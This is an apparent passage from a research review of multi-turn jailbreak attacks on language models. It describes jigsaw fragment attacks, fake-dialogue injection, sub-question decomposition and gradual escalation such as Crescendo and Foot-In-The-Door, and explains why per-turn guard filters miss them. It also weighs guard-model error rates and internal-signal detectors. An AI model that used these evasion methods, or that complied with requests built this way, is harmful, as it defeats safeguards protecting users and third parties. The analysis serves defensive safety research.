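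Ha and colleagues suggest that some tactics, such as asking the model to carry on after it has refused, depend on conversation. This is plausible, but their counts don't support it. Of 18 cases with that tactic, one fell from a high harm score in the conversation to zero in the single prompt, and two rose from zero to a high score.

These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini resisted a jigsaw attack far better when it arrived in one message, but the content was different. The red-teamers' messages were complete requests and remarks, many with their own disguise, such as a fictional setting or a role for the model to play. Those disguises remain when the messages are combined, whereas combining the fragments of a jigsaw attack undoes most of the splitting, which was the main disguise on GPT-4o. Turns may therefore matter a great deal in a jigsaw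 attack but rather little in a persuasive conversation.

The format also affects separate safety filters. Llama Guard 3 labelled 66.1% of the original conversations safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts in any one layout. Ha and colleagues present the single prompts as better at evading such a filter, but that holds only when the best of the three layouts is chosen for each conversation. Gibbs and colleagues also found that format mattered with NeMo Guardrails. When it used GPT-4 to judge messages, it missed 51.8% of coded attacks sent in a single message and none sent over several turns. But that version also flagged about 96% of harmless coded prompts, so it was blocking nearly everything split across turns.

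### The same dialogue with the turns removed

A more recent experiment strongly favours turns. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) used a program to write conversations that lead up to a harmful request, including invented replies in which the model goes along with the user. The attacker sends the whole dialogue to the target at once, with labels marking who supposedly said what. For 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, the researchers compared this with sending the same text as one user message and with sending only the last message.

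On average over four open models, 37.5% of the final requests got a nearly complete harmful answer or worse when sent alone. The rate was 73.5% with the flattened dialogue and 97.5% with labelled turns. For fully detailed harmful answers, the rates were 9%, 29% and 90%. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that the attack works because of how the conversation is organised, not because of its content.

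The comparison is biased in favour of turns. The program made up to 100 attempts at each request, always in the format with labelled turns, and used the scores to guide later attempts. The researchers then flattened dialogues that this search had produced. A text that has been found to work in one format will tend to do worse after any change.

The paper's data show that the dialogues closely fit the models they were found on. Successful dialogues sent to a different open model, with the labelled turns kept, worked 46% of the time on average over the twelve pairs of models, well below the 73.5% for flattened text on the original target. Dialogues found on Llama 3.1 70B worked on only 8% of requests against the smaller GPT-oss model. A fair test would run a second search, with the same number of attempts, for dialogues that work when flattened.

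Besides removing the turns, flattening moved the system message into the user's text. The dialogues typically opened with this message, which normally carries the operator's instructions. The final request was also disguised by its own wording. GPT-oss-120B gave a seriously harmful answer to 48% of the final requests sent alone, but to none of the 50 requests in their standard wording.

Removing the turns lowered the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B from 100% to 66% here, but made no difference to the jigsaw attack on the same model in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Bias from the search may explain part of the gap. The replies also differ, since in a jigsaw attack the model has only acknowledged some fragments, whereas in the invented dialogue it appears to have helped with the harmful project for several turns. Labels attributing those replies to the model could plausibly make it more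 willing to continue. Nobody has run both attacks on the same questions with the same judge, so this remains a hypothesis.

*MT-JailBench* (2026) is a benchmark suited to such a test because it lets researchers change one component of an attack while keeping the judge and the number of turns and retries constant.

Li and colleagues controlled for two other possible reasons that longer conversations succeed, which are that the model receives more text and that the attacker sends more messages. In gradual-escalation attacks, they found evidence that deliberately arranging the attacker's aim across turns mattered more than matched increases in text or messages. They didn't run this test on jigsaw attacks, but Gemini's results with word-by-word splitting are consistent with their finding. That version used more turns than the standard attack and succeeded about half as often.

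## Why judging each message separately misses the combined request

A per-turn filter scores each message without reading the others. To judge a whole conversation, the operator has to combine the scores, for example by taking the highest, the average or the sum. The combined score leaves out what the messages refer to and usually their order, but a jigsaw attack uses both to turn harmless pieces into a harmful request.

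### Soup and sauce

Suppose the restaurant keeps its sauce recipe secret but shares its soup recipe with anyone who asks. A customer sends three messages: "soup", "sauce", and "give the recipe for the first". He is asking for the soup recipe, which the assistant may share. If he swaps the first two messages, he is asking for the secret sauce recipe.

The filter gives each message the same score in both conversations because the text is the same. Suppose "soup" scores 0.05, "sauce" 0.30 and the last message 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows four ways of combining the scores. The fourth is a weighted average, which Corll (2026) describes in *Peak + Accumulation* as a natural first attempt at scoring a conversation. The weights rise evenly from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last.

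| Combined score | Soup first (allowed) | Sauce first (secret) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average weighted towards later messages | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The first three scores ignore order, so no threshold can block the request for the secret and allow the request for soup. The weighted average depends on order, but it gives the harmless request the higher score, so any threshold low enough to block the request for the secret would also block the request for soup.

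Giving earlier messages more weight would fix this pair of conversations, but it would fail when the customer ends with "give the recipe for the second", because then the other order is the harmful one. In fact no weights can work. Let the filter give each message any score at all, even a different score at each position, written s₁, s₂ and s₃. The operator adds the three scores and blocks at a threshold t. To get all four conversations right, the scores must satisfy:

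- s₁(sauce) + s₂(soup) + s₃(first) ≥ t
- s₁(soup) + s₂(sauce) + s₃(second) ≥ t
- s₁(soup) + s₂(sauce) + s₃(first) < t
- s₁(sauce) + s₂(soup) + s₃(second) < t

The first two lines add up to at least 2t and the last two to less than 2t. Both totals are sums of the same six scores, so the four requirements contradict each other.

A more accurate filter would have the same problem, since neither "soup" nor "sauce" is harmful by itself. A more elaborate rule could get all four conversations right, for example by using the scores to work out which message came first, but it would then be using the scores as a code for the text. It is simpler to keep the text and judge it together. This argument shows only that a filter needs the information in the combined messages. A filter that has this information may still use it badly.

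*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result about AI agents. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability individually may reach it together if it requires several other capabilities at once. Checking each agent separately therefore does not guarantee that the pair is safe. The proof concerns what agents can do, so it supports the filter argument only by analogy.

### Averages and sums

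*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) calls averaging per-turn risk "insufficient by construction" and cites Corll. Corll's proof is narrower than the soup-and-sauce argument. It shows that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it. If the filter blocks at 0.7 and every message scores 0.5, the average is still 0.5 after twenty messages. Corll wrote nine multi-turn attacks by hand to test this. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and got through, although every user message in them matched a suspicious pattern.

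Corll's remedy starts from the highest score and adds to it:

score = highest + 0.45 × (share of messages that match a pattern) + 0.15 × (kinds of pattern beyond the first)

The formula also adds bonuses for steadily rising scores and for near-repeats of the same message. On 10,654 conversations, it caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. However, Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences typical of prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions), and the filter searches for such phrases. On two other collections, whose attacks used ordinary language, both the average and the new formula caught nothing. Corll left these collections out of the main results because he considered their attacks beyond what pattern matching can detect.

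A jigsaw attack would probably fare like those two collections, because its fragments match no suspicious pattern. The set-up instruction might match one, since Corll's filter gives a score of 0.4 to messages that tell the model to remember something for later. But if seven unremarkable messages followed, the conversation would score about 0.46, well below the threshold of 0.7. Corll wanted conversations with a single suspicious message to pass, and included 60 harmless ones to make sure they did.

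Adding up the message scores has the opposite problem, because the total grows with the length of the conversation. If an ordinary message scores 0.05, a customer who asks fourteen questions about opening hours and parking would reach 0.7.

### What a lower threshold costs

The operator could instead lower the threshold until the filter blocks the fragments. But the restaurant's filter gives the same text the same score whoever sends it, so at 0.30 it would block everyone who mentions sauce, including a customer who asks whether the sauce contains nuts. To stop an attacker who cuts the word in half, the operator would have to lower the threshold to the score of ordinary text, and the filter would then block questions about soup too.

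Attacks are also rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged conversations are harmless. In Corll's test, where attacks made up 5.5% of the conversations, 81.5% of those flagged were attacks. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, a filter with the same error rates would be correct for only 7% of the conversations it flagged.

Actual filters often have higher error rates than that. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), which tested multi-turn attacks on medical chatbots, reports that one classifier wrongly flagged 45% of harmless questions. A better one, using Claude, wrongly flagged 16%.

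Guida and colleagues' comparison of three published guard models shows what stricter filtering achieves. Each guard judged messages and replies without tracking the conversation. The test used 50 attacks that split harmful requests into sub-questions, and 120 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Guard model | Attacks blocked before any harmful answer, % | Harmless prompts refused, % |
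|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma | 28 | 18 |
| Granite Guardian | 36 | 21 |

The stricter guards blocked more attacks but also more harmless prompts. Even with Granite Guardian, the strictest, 20% of the attacks succeeded. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than the last column suggests, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Input filter, output filter and model

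An input filter that reads single messages can't do much better than this, because the information it lacks is in the other messages.

An output filter that checks each reply separately can still catch a jigsaw attack, because the entire answer arrives in one reply. Li and colleagues' claim that turn-local safety mechanisms are "structurally insufficient" against multi-turn jailbreaks is therefore too strong for output filters facing this attack. Yang and colleagues' 77% success rate per attempt is the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful, so an output filter running the same model might have blocked many of those replies.

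An output filter that read only the reply would have had a harder task, though, because Llama Guard, as the judge, also had the original question. The 77% also doesn't measure how many harmful answers such a filter would miss, because any that Llama Guard failed to recognise were counted as failed attacks.

Guida and colleagues measured the value of checking replies more directly. Their system, which also runs three checks before the model answers, stopped 39 of the 50 sub-question attacks, 21 of them with the reply check. Removing that check raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 16%, and from 14% to 32% on 50 conversations written by human attackers. But the reply check alone stopped only 60% of the sub-question attacks and 66% of the human-written ones. The samples are small, and the model that judged success comes from the same family as the one that ran the checks.

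The target model has the most information. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, by Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), tested whether models refuse a harmful request that they have to work out themselves. A language model rewrote each of 100 requests from AdvBench as two, three or four incomplete pieces of information. The researchers placed the pieces in one long input, followed by a neutral instruction to combine them. In the control condition, the same input contained the original request word for word.

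With two pieces, the model only had to combine them. With three, each piece depended on the one before. With four, the model also had to infer an unstated idea that connected them. The table gives the percentage of safe outcomes, averaged over 15 models, for different lengths of surrounding text.

| Surrounding text | Request stated | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
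| None | 100 | 60 | 54 | 52 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
| 64,000 tokens | 95 | 45 | 41 | 40 |

The models could evidently find and join the pieces. When Fu and colleagues split up harmless goals in a similar way, the models reconstructed them accurately, and the position of the pieces in the text made little difference. An attack also counted as successful only if the judge gave the answer the top score for harmfulness, so confused or partial answers didn't count.

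Safety rates varied widely between models. Across the nine conditions that split the request into pieces, GPT-5.2 stayed safe in 67% to 92% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13% to 27%. Longer text lowered the average rate, but not the rate for every model. With two pieces, the rate for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B fell from 91% to 44% as the text grew, while the rate for Qwen3-Next rose from 57% to 69%.

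The experiment isolates the step in a jigsaw attack where the model has all the information it needs and must recognise a harmful request that nobody has stated. It wasn't itself a jigsaw attack, because it didn't split the request across turns, cut up words or tell the model to wait for a signal.

### Does refusal depend on explicit wording?

Yang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to safeguards reacting to explicitly harmful words. Fu and colleagues' averages fit this explanation well, since the models nearly always refused the stated request but often answered the implied one. The attack's lower success on GPT-4o when the model could write out the joined question also fits.

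Explicit wording makes refusal more likely, by an amount that differs between models, but other results show that models sometimes answer explicit requests and sometimes refuse without explicit wording. After the set-up instruction, GPT-4 answered most harmful questions even when they were whole and in plain words, while GPT-4o sometimes refused at the last fragment, before anyone had written the question out. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the outcomes were safe when the input contained only pieces and no surrounding text.

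Whether a model accepts a harmful request also depends on which parts of it are explicit. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) took 147 harmful requests to AI agents and separately neutralised the topic, the requested action and the details that made the request specific. Across seven models, neutralising the action changed the acceptance rate by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the details. The effect of neutralising the action ranged from 40 points on Llama 3.2 3B to about 6 points in the opposite direction on Mistral 7B.

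If this pattern is general, the models respond mainly to what the user wants done and less to sensitive subjects. No single fragment states what the user wants done. However, the edits changed both the vocabulary and the meaning of each request, and sometimes made it sound unnatural, so the experiment can't show whether the agents were reacting to the words or to the meaning.

Fu and colleagues also found that models refused more often when they reasoned more before answering. Judging by the written reasoning, this was partly because they recognised the harmful purpose more often. This result fits either view, because reasoning may give a model more opportunity to judge what the user wants, or it may put the implied request into explicit words, which then trigger a refusal in the usual way. To test which explanation is right, researchers would have to let a model reason at length without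 letting it state the request.

Another possibility is that the training data doesn't cover this situation. *TRACE* (2026) argues formally that training a model on individual responses may not protect it in conversations unlike those it was trained on. A history of fragments and acknowledgements could well be one of these. If so, adding split requests to the training data should help even when nobody writes out the combined question. The argument shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

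*TRACE* also argues that small risks add up over a long conversation. If Eₜ is the event of an unsafe reply at turn t, then

P(at least one unsafe reply) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(E_T)

This is an upper limit, so the risk could grow with the number of turns, but the limit doesn't prove that it does. The limit also has little to do with jigsaw attacks, where the model only acknowledges fragments until its final reply, which carries almost all the risk.

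### Signals inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Two studies from September 2026 looked inside open models for evidence of which happens during multi-turn attacks. Both measured how well an internal signal separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

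Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the hidden states for harmful conversations and for harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The further a new hidden state lies along the resulting direction, the more the conversation resembles the harmful examples.

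They derived the directions from 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and tested them on 50 new goals of each kind. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each training goal, an attacking program made 20 attempts of up to ten turns with each of three methods. Crescendo escalates gradually, ActorAttack approaches the goal through questions about people or things connected with it, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating programs to plan a conversation and then carry it out.

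The harmfulness signal grew clearer as the conversations went on, most of all with Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was generally clearest when the model had the full history, and weaker when the researchers removed the earlier turns or condensed the conversation into one message. Husieva and Alvarez plot the AUC values without listing them, so it is easier to tell whether the signal rose or fell than by how much. They also computed a second direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, as a stand-in for refusal, and it aligned only weakly with the harmfulness direction. They conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding the harm from the model.

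That reading is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The researchers observed the hidden states but didn't alter them to see whether the model's behaviour changed. A failed attack isn't always a refusal, since the model may have given a useless answer. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that the later turns may simply contain more openly harmful wording. The harmless test goals include how to cook a turkey in a roasting bag, so subject matter may also account for part of the separation.

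An earlier study by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) partly conflicts with this finding. As Crescendo conversations went on, Llama 3 8B's hidden states for its own reply moved towards those typical of harmless text. Both findings could be true if the model represents the user's messages as harmful but its own reply as an ordinary continuation. The earlier study covered only five attacks on one model.

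In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a detector built for single prompts also works on conversations. The detector, GradSafe, pairs the user's text with a short agreeable reply such as "Sure". It then calculates the gradient, which is how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to require similar changes, so the score is the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree) between the new gradient and a stored average for harmful prompts:

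S(x) = cos(∇L(x), g_unsafe)

Sheta and colleagues applied this to the user's messages only, before the model replied. They scored the messages one at a time, then in consecutive groups, then all together. When they scored messages singly or in groups, they used the highest score as the conversation's score.

The result depended on which harmless conversations the researchers used for comparison. With groups of three messages, the detector separated 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from 183 artificial harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98. When they replaced the artificial conversations with 2,000 real ones of similar length to the attacks, the AUC fell to 0.76. The threshold that suited the artificial conversations wrongly flagged 9% of them and 91% of the real ones.

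The next table gives the AUC against the real conversations.

| Attacks and target model | One message | Three | Seven | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Even at its best setting, the detector caught only 51% of the attacks when allowed to flag one harmless conversation in ten. It mostly rated Crescendo attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to the polite, formal wording of the Crescendo messages and to the harmful content appearing in the replies, which the detector doesn't read.

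Husieva and Alvarez found a signal that grew clearer for Crescendo on Llama 3.1 8B, while Sheta and colleagues found nothing useful, possibly because their methods differed. Husieva and Alvarez gave the model the full conversation, including replies, and got their clearest signal from directions computed on multi-turn attacks, though those directions worked less well on a different kind of attack. Sheta and colleagues used a reference taken from single prompts. A detector may be able to find the harm if it has the whole conversation and its builder knows what kind of attack to expect.

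Neither study separately tested attacks that send a request in fragments. Husieva and Alvarez's three methods all use complete messages. Sheta and colleagues' human-written attacks cover more tactics, including obfuscation, and a few may involve some splitting. So it remains unknown whether a model's internal signal of harm would jump when the last fragment arrives, as GPT-4o's early refusals suggest it would.

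Despite the soup-and-sauce argument, scoring one message at a time worked best on the human-written attacks against Llama. Of those 537 conversations, 146 used the tactic that the collection calls a direct request, and many of the others probably contained at least one message that looked suspicious alone. Such a message is harder to detect when it is scored together with the harmless text around it. A jigsaw conversation has no such message after the set-up instruction and little unrelated text, so scoring all its messages together might work better than it did in these tests.

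## How sending fragments differs from gradual escalation

In a jigsaw attack, the target model can't tell what the user wants until most of the pieces have arrived. In gradual escalation, the model understands and answers every message, and the attacker uses each answer to make the next request look like a small step.

### How a conversation escalates

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced Crescendo, the usual example of gradual escalation, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with a general question on a subject close to the forbidden one, then repeatedly asks the model to say more about something in its own reply until a reply contains what he wanted.

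A customer of the restaurant might ask how the house sauce came about. The assistant replies that the founder adapted a sauce from Naples. The customer asks what cooks in Naples put in theirs, and then which of those ingredients the founder changed. Any curious diner might ask these questions. The customer never has to write the word "recipe", because he can refer to what the assistant has already written.

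The replies therefore give the attacker material for the next request. They may also make the model less likely to refuse. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that models tend to continue patterns and pay particular attention to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves. The researchers think that once a model has written enough on a subject, that text can lead it to comply despite its training to refuse.

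The attacker also adapts to refusals. When a model refused, Russinovich and colleagues usually edited the refused message and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the conversation. Where the chat service didn't allow editing, they started over. They also wrote a program that automates this. It uses a language model to write each question and gets feedback on whether the target has refused.

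*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) made escalation more systematic. The method is named after a finding in psychology that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. In a 1966 experiment, people who had put up a small road-safety sign were much more willing to put up a big one.

In this attack, a helper model first writes a series of requests that escalate from harmless to forbidden, with twelve levels in the main experiment. A program sends them in order. If the target refuses one, the program deletes that request from the conversation and checks the last reply before it. If that reply was more cautious than its request called for, the program asks the target to revise the reply. Otherwise, it tries a request between the last accepted one and the refused one. The attack averaged 16 queries per forbidden question.

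The attack may not depend on the human psychology it is compared to. The person with the small sign remembers agreeing to it, while a language model has only the text of the conversation. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' attack worked even though it used invented replies and the target had never agreed to anything. A written record of earlier cooperation seems to be enough, even if the target didn't write it.

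A jigsaw attack depends much less on the model's replies than gradual escalation does, and the attacker can write all his messages before the conversation starts. But in both attacks, the model usually answers in plain words that an output filter can read. Russinovich and colleagues tried ten tasks by hand on Google's Gemini service with the Gemini Pro model. The model complied with all ten, but an output filter intervened on two.

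### Questions whose answers add up

Sub-question decomposition divides one forbidden request into parts, as a jigsaw attack does, but each part is a complete question that the model answers, as in gradual escalation.

In *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of the attack. They split each of the 520 AdvBench questions into milder ones, first by hand, with an average of 2.43 per question, and then with GPT-4, with an average of 2. Some of the milder questions asked about the opposite of the harmful goal, such as how to prevent it. In the last turn, they asked the target model to combine its earlier answers or reverse them. In the restaurant, the customer might ask which ingredients would ruin the house sauce, and then ask for the opposite of that advice.

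Zhou and colleagues note that safety training held up well in every turn except the last, when the model combined the harmful knowledge. That turn therefore resembles the signal to combine the fragments in a jigsaw attack, except that the model combines its own answers rather than the user's words.

Zhou and colleagues judged the whole dialogue, because a single reply might not look harmful. This made the results depend heavily on the judge. For the questions divided by hand, GPT-4 labelled 81% of Gemini Pro's dialogues harmful, while Llama Guard labelled 20%. When GPT-4 was the target, the figures were 39% and 9%. After looking at some cases, the researchers preferred GPT-4's labels because they thought it was better at noticing harm spread over several turns. They may be right, but it's hard to say how harmful a set of mild answers is when nobody has combined them into one.

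Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, split the work among three programs running on the same language model. The first breaks the forbidden question into sub-questions, the second answers them one at a time, and the third combines the answers. They say the attack works because each program receives only part of the task, so nothing triggers the model's safeguards.

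This explanation fits only the program that answers the sub-questions. The first program receives the forbidden question in plain words because it has to split the question up, and the last receives it again with all the answers. The model therefore had two clear chances to refuse. Perhaps models refuse less often when the task looks like planning or editing than when someone asks them a question directly. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where it answered most harmful questions put to it in plain words after the set-up instruction.

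Who combines the answers also matters for defense. A filter on the input to Srivastav and Zhang's last program could detect the forbidden question, which is written out in full there. If the attacker combines the answers himself, there is no such input to filter.

### The three methods compared

The last column of the table gives the basis for each row. "By design" means the entry follows from how the attack works, so it needs no experiment.

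| | Jigsaw attack | Sub-question decomposition | Gradual escalation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a turn contains | A piece of a sentence | A complete, milder question | A complete request, a little bolder than the last | By design |
| Whether replies matter | Little: the model only acknowledges the pieces | Yes: they hold the information | Yes: the next request builds on them | By design, with some measurements for escalation |
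| When harmful content first appears | In the last reply | When someone combines the answers | In a reply that may come early or late | Measured for escalation, otherwise inferred |
| Who combines the parts | The target model | The attacker, or a model he asks to do it | Nobody has to, since each reply continues the last | By design |
| What the target must be able to do | Remember the pieces, rebuild the question and wait | Answer ordinary questions | Keep track of a conversation | Partly measured for jigsaw attacks, otherwise inferred |
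| How risk looks over time | Almost none, then a jump after the signal | Low in each reply, higher in total | Rises, on some models in a single jump | Measured for escalation, otherwise inferred |

An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some support to the row on replies. They ran three seven-turn versions of X-Teaming, the attack that plans a conversation and then carries it out. The first version followed one fixed plan and succeeded on 51% of questions, averaged over four target models. The second chose among several plans according to how well each was scoring, and reached 60%. In the third, a language model read the whole conversation and decided what to do next, which raised the average to 74%. Reading the replies evidently helps an attacker, but a fixed plan still worked about half the time.

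*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming, says that models with little or no memory of the conversation resist Crescendo better. This is reasonable, but memory matters even more in a jigsaw attack. A model that loses the start of an escalating conversation still has a complete request to respond to, while one that loses the first half of a split question may have nothing it can answer. GPT-4o-mini joined fragments wrongly, and Feng and colleagues found higher success rates on larger models, which is evidence that jigsaw attacks need a capable target.

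The row on risk over time is based on another of Li and colleagues' experiments. They used MRCJ, an attack that asks increasingly malicious questions leading up to a forbidden one. In one version, the malice rose by one level in each of four rounds. A judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average across seven models rose from 2.90 in the first round to 3.68, 4.03 and 4.19 in the next three.

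Few of the models climbed that steadily. Gemma 2 came closest, going from 1.28 to 3.62 in fairly even steps. Llama 3 stayed at about 1 for two rounds and then jumped to 3.02, which is rather like what one would expect from a jigsaw attack. Vicuna 7B scored 4.88 in the first round. Gradually escalating requests therefore don't always produce a gradual rise in harmful output.

### Where a taxonomy puts fragments

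Li and colleagues' systematization from August 2026 covers 45 methods of multi-turn attack. They sort them by how the attacker organises his harmful aim, into four categories:

- Dialogue escalation: earlier turns create a context in which a later forbidden request seems reasonable.
- Strategy refinement: the attacker keeps the same goal and plans or revises the route to it.
- Trajectory branching: the attacker explores several related conversations and uses what he learns in one to guide the others.
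- Session splitting: the attacker divides the goal among separate sessions and combines the results outside them.

A method can belong to several categories in Li and colleagues' classification. They put the jigsaw attack only under dialogue escalation, in a subgroup for task decomposition, alongside Zhou and colleagues' attack. They put Srivastav and Zhang's method under both dialogue escalation and session splitting.

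The label partly fits the jigsaw attack, which takes place in one conversation, follows a template, and becomes visible to a monitor that reads the whole session. But the fragment "sau" doesn't make "ce" seem more reasonable, and nothing escalates between them. The description of the subgroup doesn't fit well either, because it concerns harmless-looking sub-questions whose answers someone later puts together, and the fragments of a jigsaw attack have no answers.

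The dialogue-escalation category is very broad. It covers any attack that uses the content of earlier turns, as almost every multi-turn attack does, and 40 of the 45 methods carry the label. The reviewers also found some of the boundaries hard to draw. They initially agreed on how to classify 40 of the 45 methods and settled the rest by discussion. The taxonomy is better suited to working out how much of an attack a monitor has to read, one of its purposes, than to separating fragments from escalation.

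### Organisation against length

Li and colleagues found evidence in two tests that the arrangement of an escalating conversation matters more than its length or the number of messages.

In the first test, Li and colleagues tried the foot-in-the-door attack on 100 harmful requests. They compared it with asking directly and with a persistent attacker who rephrased the same request up to ten times after refusals. The foot-in-the-door attack also had ten turns. GPT-4o judged the replies, and an attack succeeded if at least one reply was sufficiently harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

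| Target model | Asked directly | Same request repeated | Foot-in-the-door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repeating the request added 4 points on average, and escalation added 50. More queries alone clearly didn't explain the result.

It's less clear that the arrangement explains all of it. Li and colleagues ran Weng and colleagues' program with its default settings, which delete refused requests from the conversation. The persistent attacker's conversation presumably filled up with refusals, which may well have made the model more likely to refuse again. A fairer comparison would also delete the refusals when the attacker repeats himself.

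The second test used MRCJ with 50 AdvBench questions as the final targets. The questions leading up to each target came in rising order of malice, in random order, or entirely from the mild end. Li and colleagues kept the number of turns the same. These are the percentages of target questions that succeeded:

| Target model | Rising order | Mild questions throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
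| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna 13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |
| Average | 89 | 77 | 60 |

Li and colleagues write that rising order did best on every model, but it tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. Several other gaps are small. The 8-point gap between rising order and mild questions on ChatGLM is a difference of four questions out of 50. The experiment with four rounds, which used a similar steady rise, ended at 96% on ChatGLM and 68% on Llama 3, compared with 74% and 82% here. Differences of 10 or 20 points may therefore not mean much.

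Only Llama 3 shows a large advantage for rising order over both random order and mild questions. The Vicuna results are strange. Mild questions worked well on those models, which suggests that escalation isn't essential, but random order hardly worked, which suggests that the amount of text isn't all that matters.

The second test therefore gives some support to the idea that arrangement matters, but it also shows that a series of mild questions can achieve most of the effect without escalating.

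The best arrangement also differed between models. Li and colleagues tried seven ways of distributing the same total increase over the four rounds. A steady rise had the highest average success at the end, 90%. But on Llama 3, a schedule that paused early and made its largest jump at the end reached 96%, compared with 68% for the steady rise. On Qwen2, the same schedule reached only 28%, compared with 100% for the steady rise.

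Shuffling the turns of a jigsaw attack, or repeating one of them, would tell us little. The fragments form a sentence, so shuffling them would usually destroy the question, and repeating one fragment would never produce a question. In an escalating conversation, every request makes sense by itself, so it's unclear whether the order matters.

### How much of the conversation an attack needs

An attacker may need several turns to find a line of questioning that works, but once he has found it, he may not need to repeat the whole conversation. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, published in October, measured how much of it he needs. They took attacks that had already worked, removed the earliest user messages, and sent the rest word for word in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. The shortest run of final messages that got about the same harmfulness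 score is what they call the effective horizon:

H = min { k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε }

Here v is the original attack's score, ṽₖ is the score from sending only the last k messages, and ε is the drop in score the researchers allow. Dividing H by the original number of messages gives the share of the conversation the attack needed.

The main sample came from running X-Teaming against Llama 3.3 70B and TROJail, which trains a language model to write attacks, against Llama 3.1 8B. Each method used 200 harmful requests and at most five turns per attack. The average share was between about 0.5 and 0.6 for successful attacks of three or more turns. Few of the X-Teaming attacks had taken all five turns, so Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming on 1,500 requests to get more. The 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average share of 0.51.

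In two-turn attacks, the share can only be 0.5 or 1. It averaged 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% of X-Teaming cases and 64% of TROJail cases.

These figures probably make the attacks look shorter than they are. A five-turn attack has four shorter versions, and only one of them has to succeed. If each has an independent 30% chance of succeeding, at least one will succeed about 76% of the time, even though none is reliable. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates, and that the result depends on the judge.

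They also stress that replaying an attack is different from discovering it, which qualifies the idea that escalation depends on the model's replies. The attacker may need those replies to work out what to ask next, but the exact replies matter less once he has written his messages, because the later ones often worked even when the target had answered differently.

The sample included no attack that sends fragments. Wei and colleagues also tested ActorBreaker later in the paper, but it too sends complete requests. A jigsaw attack would probably score close to 1 on their measure. They remove messages from the beginning, so the attack would lose its set-up instruction first, then the opening words of the question. An assistant that received only "ce" and a signal to begin would not know what to do. The attack may still work with a little text missing, since a model can often guess a missing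 word or two, but nobody has measured how much it can lose.

If that is right, an attacker who escalates uses many of the turns to search for something that works, while the turns of a jigsaw attack contain the request itself. A monitor that reads only the latest messages could therefore miss part of a jigsaw request. It might still recognise an escalating attack, because the last few messages often contain enough to make that attack work.

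### Where the distinction blurs

Real attackers have no reason to keep to one method. Of the 45 methods in Li and colleagues' taxonomy, 33 have more than one label. The professional red-teamers who wrote the 537 human-written conversations have three labels, for escalating, changing strategy and exploring several branches. A customer could gradually steer the conversation towards sauces and split only the word he expects a filter to catch across several messages. His attack would be partly an escalation and partly a jigsaw.

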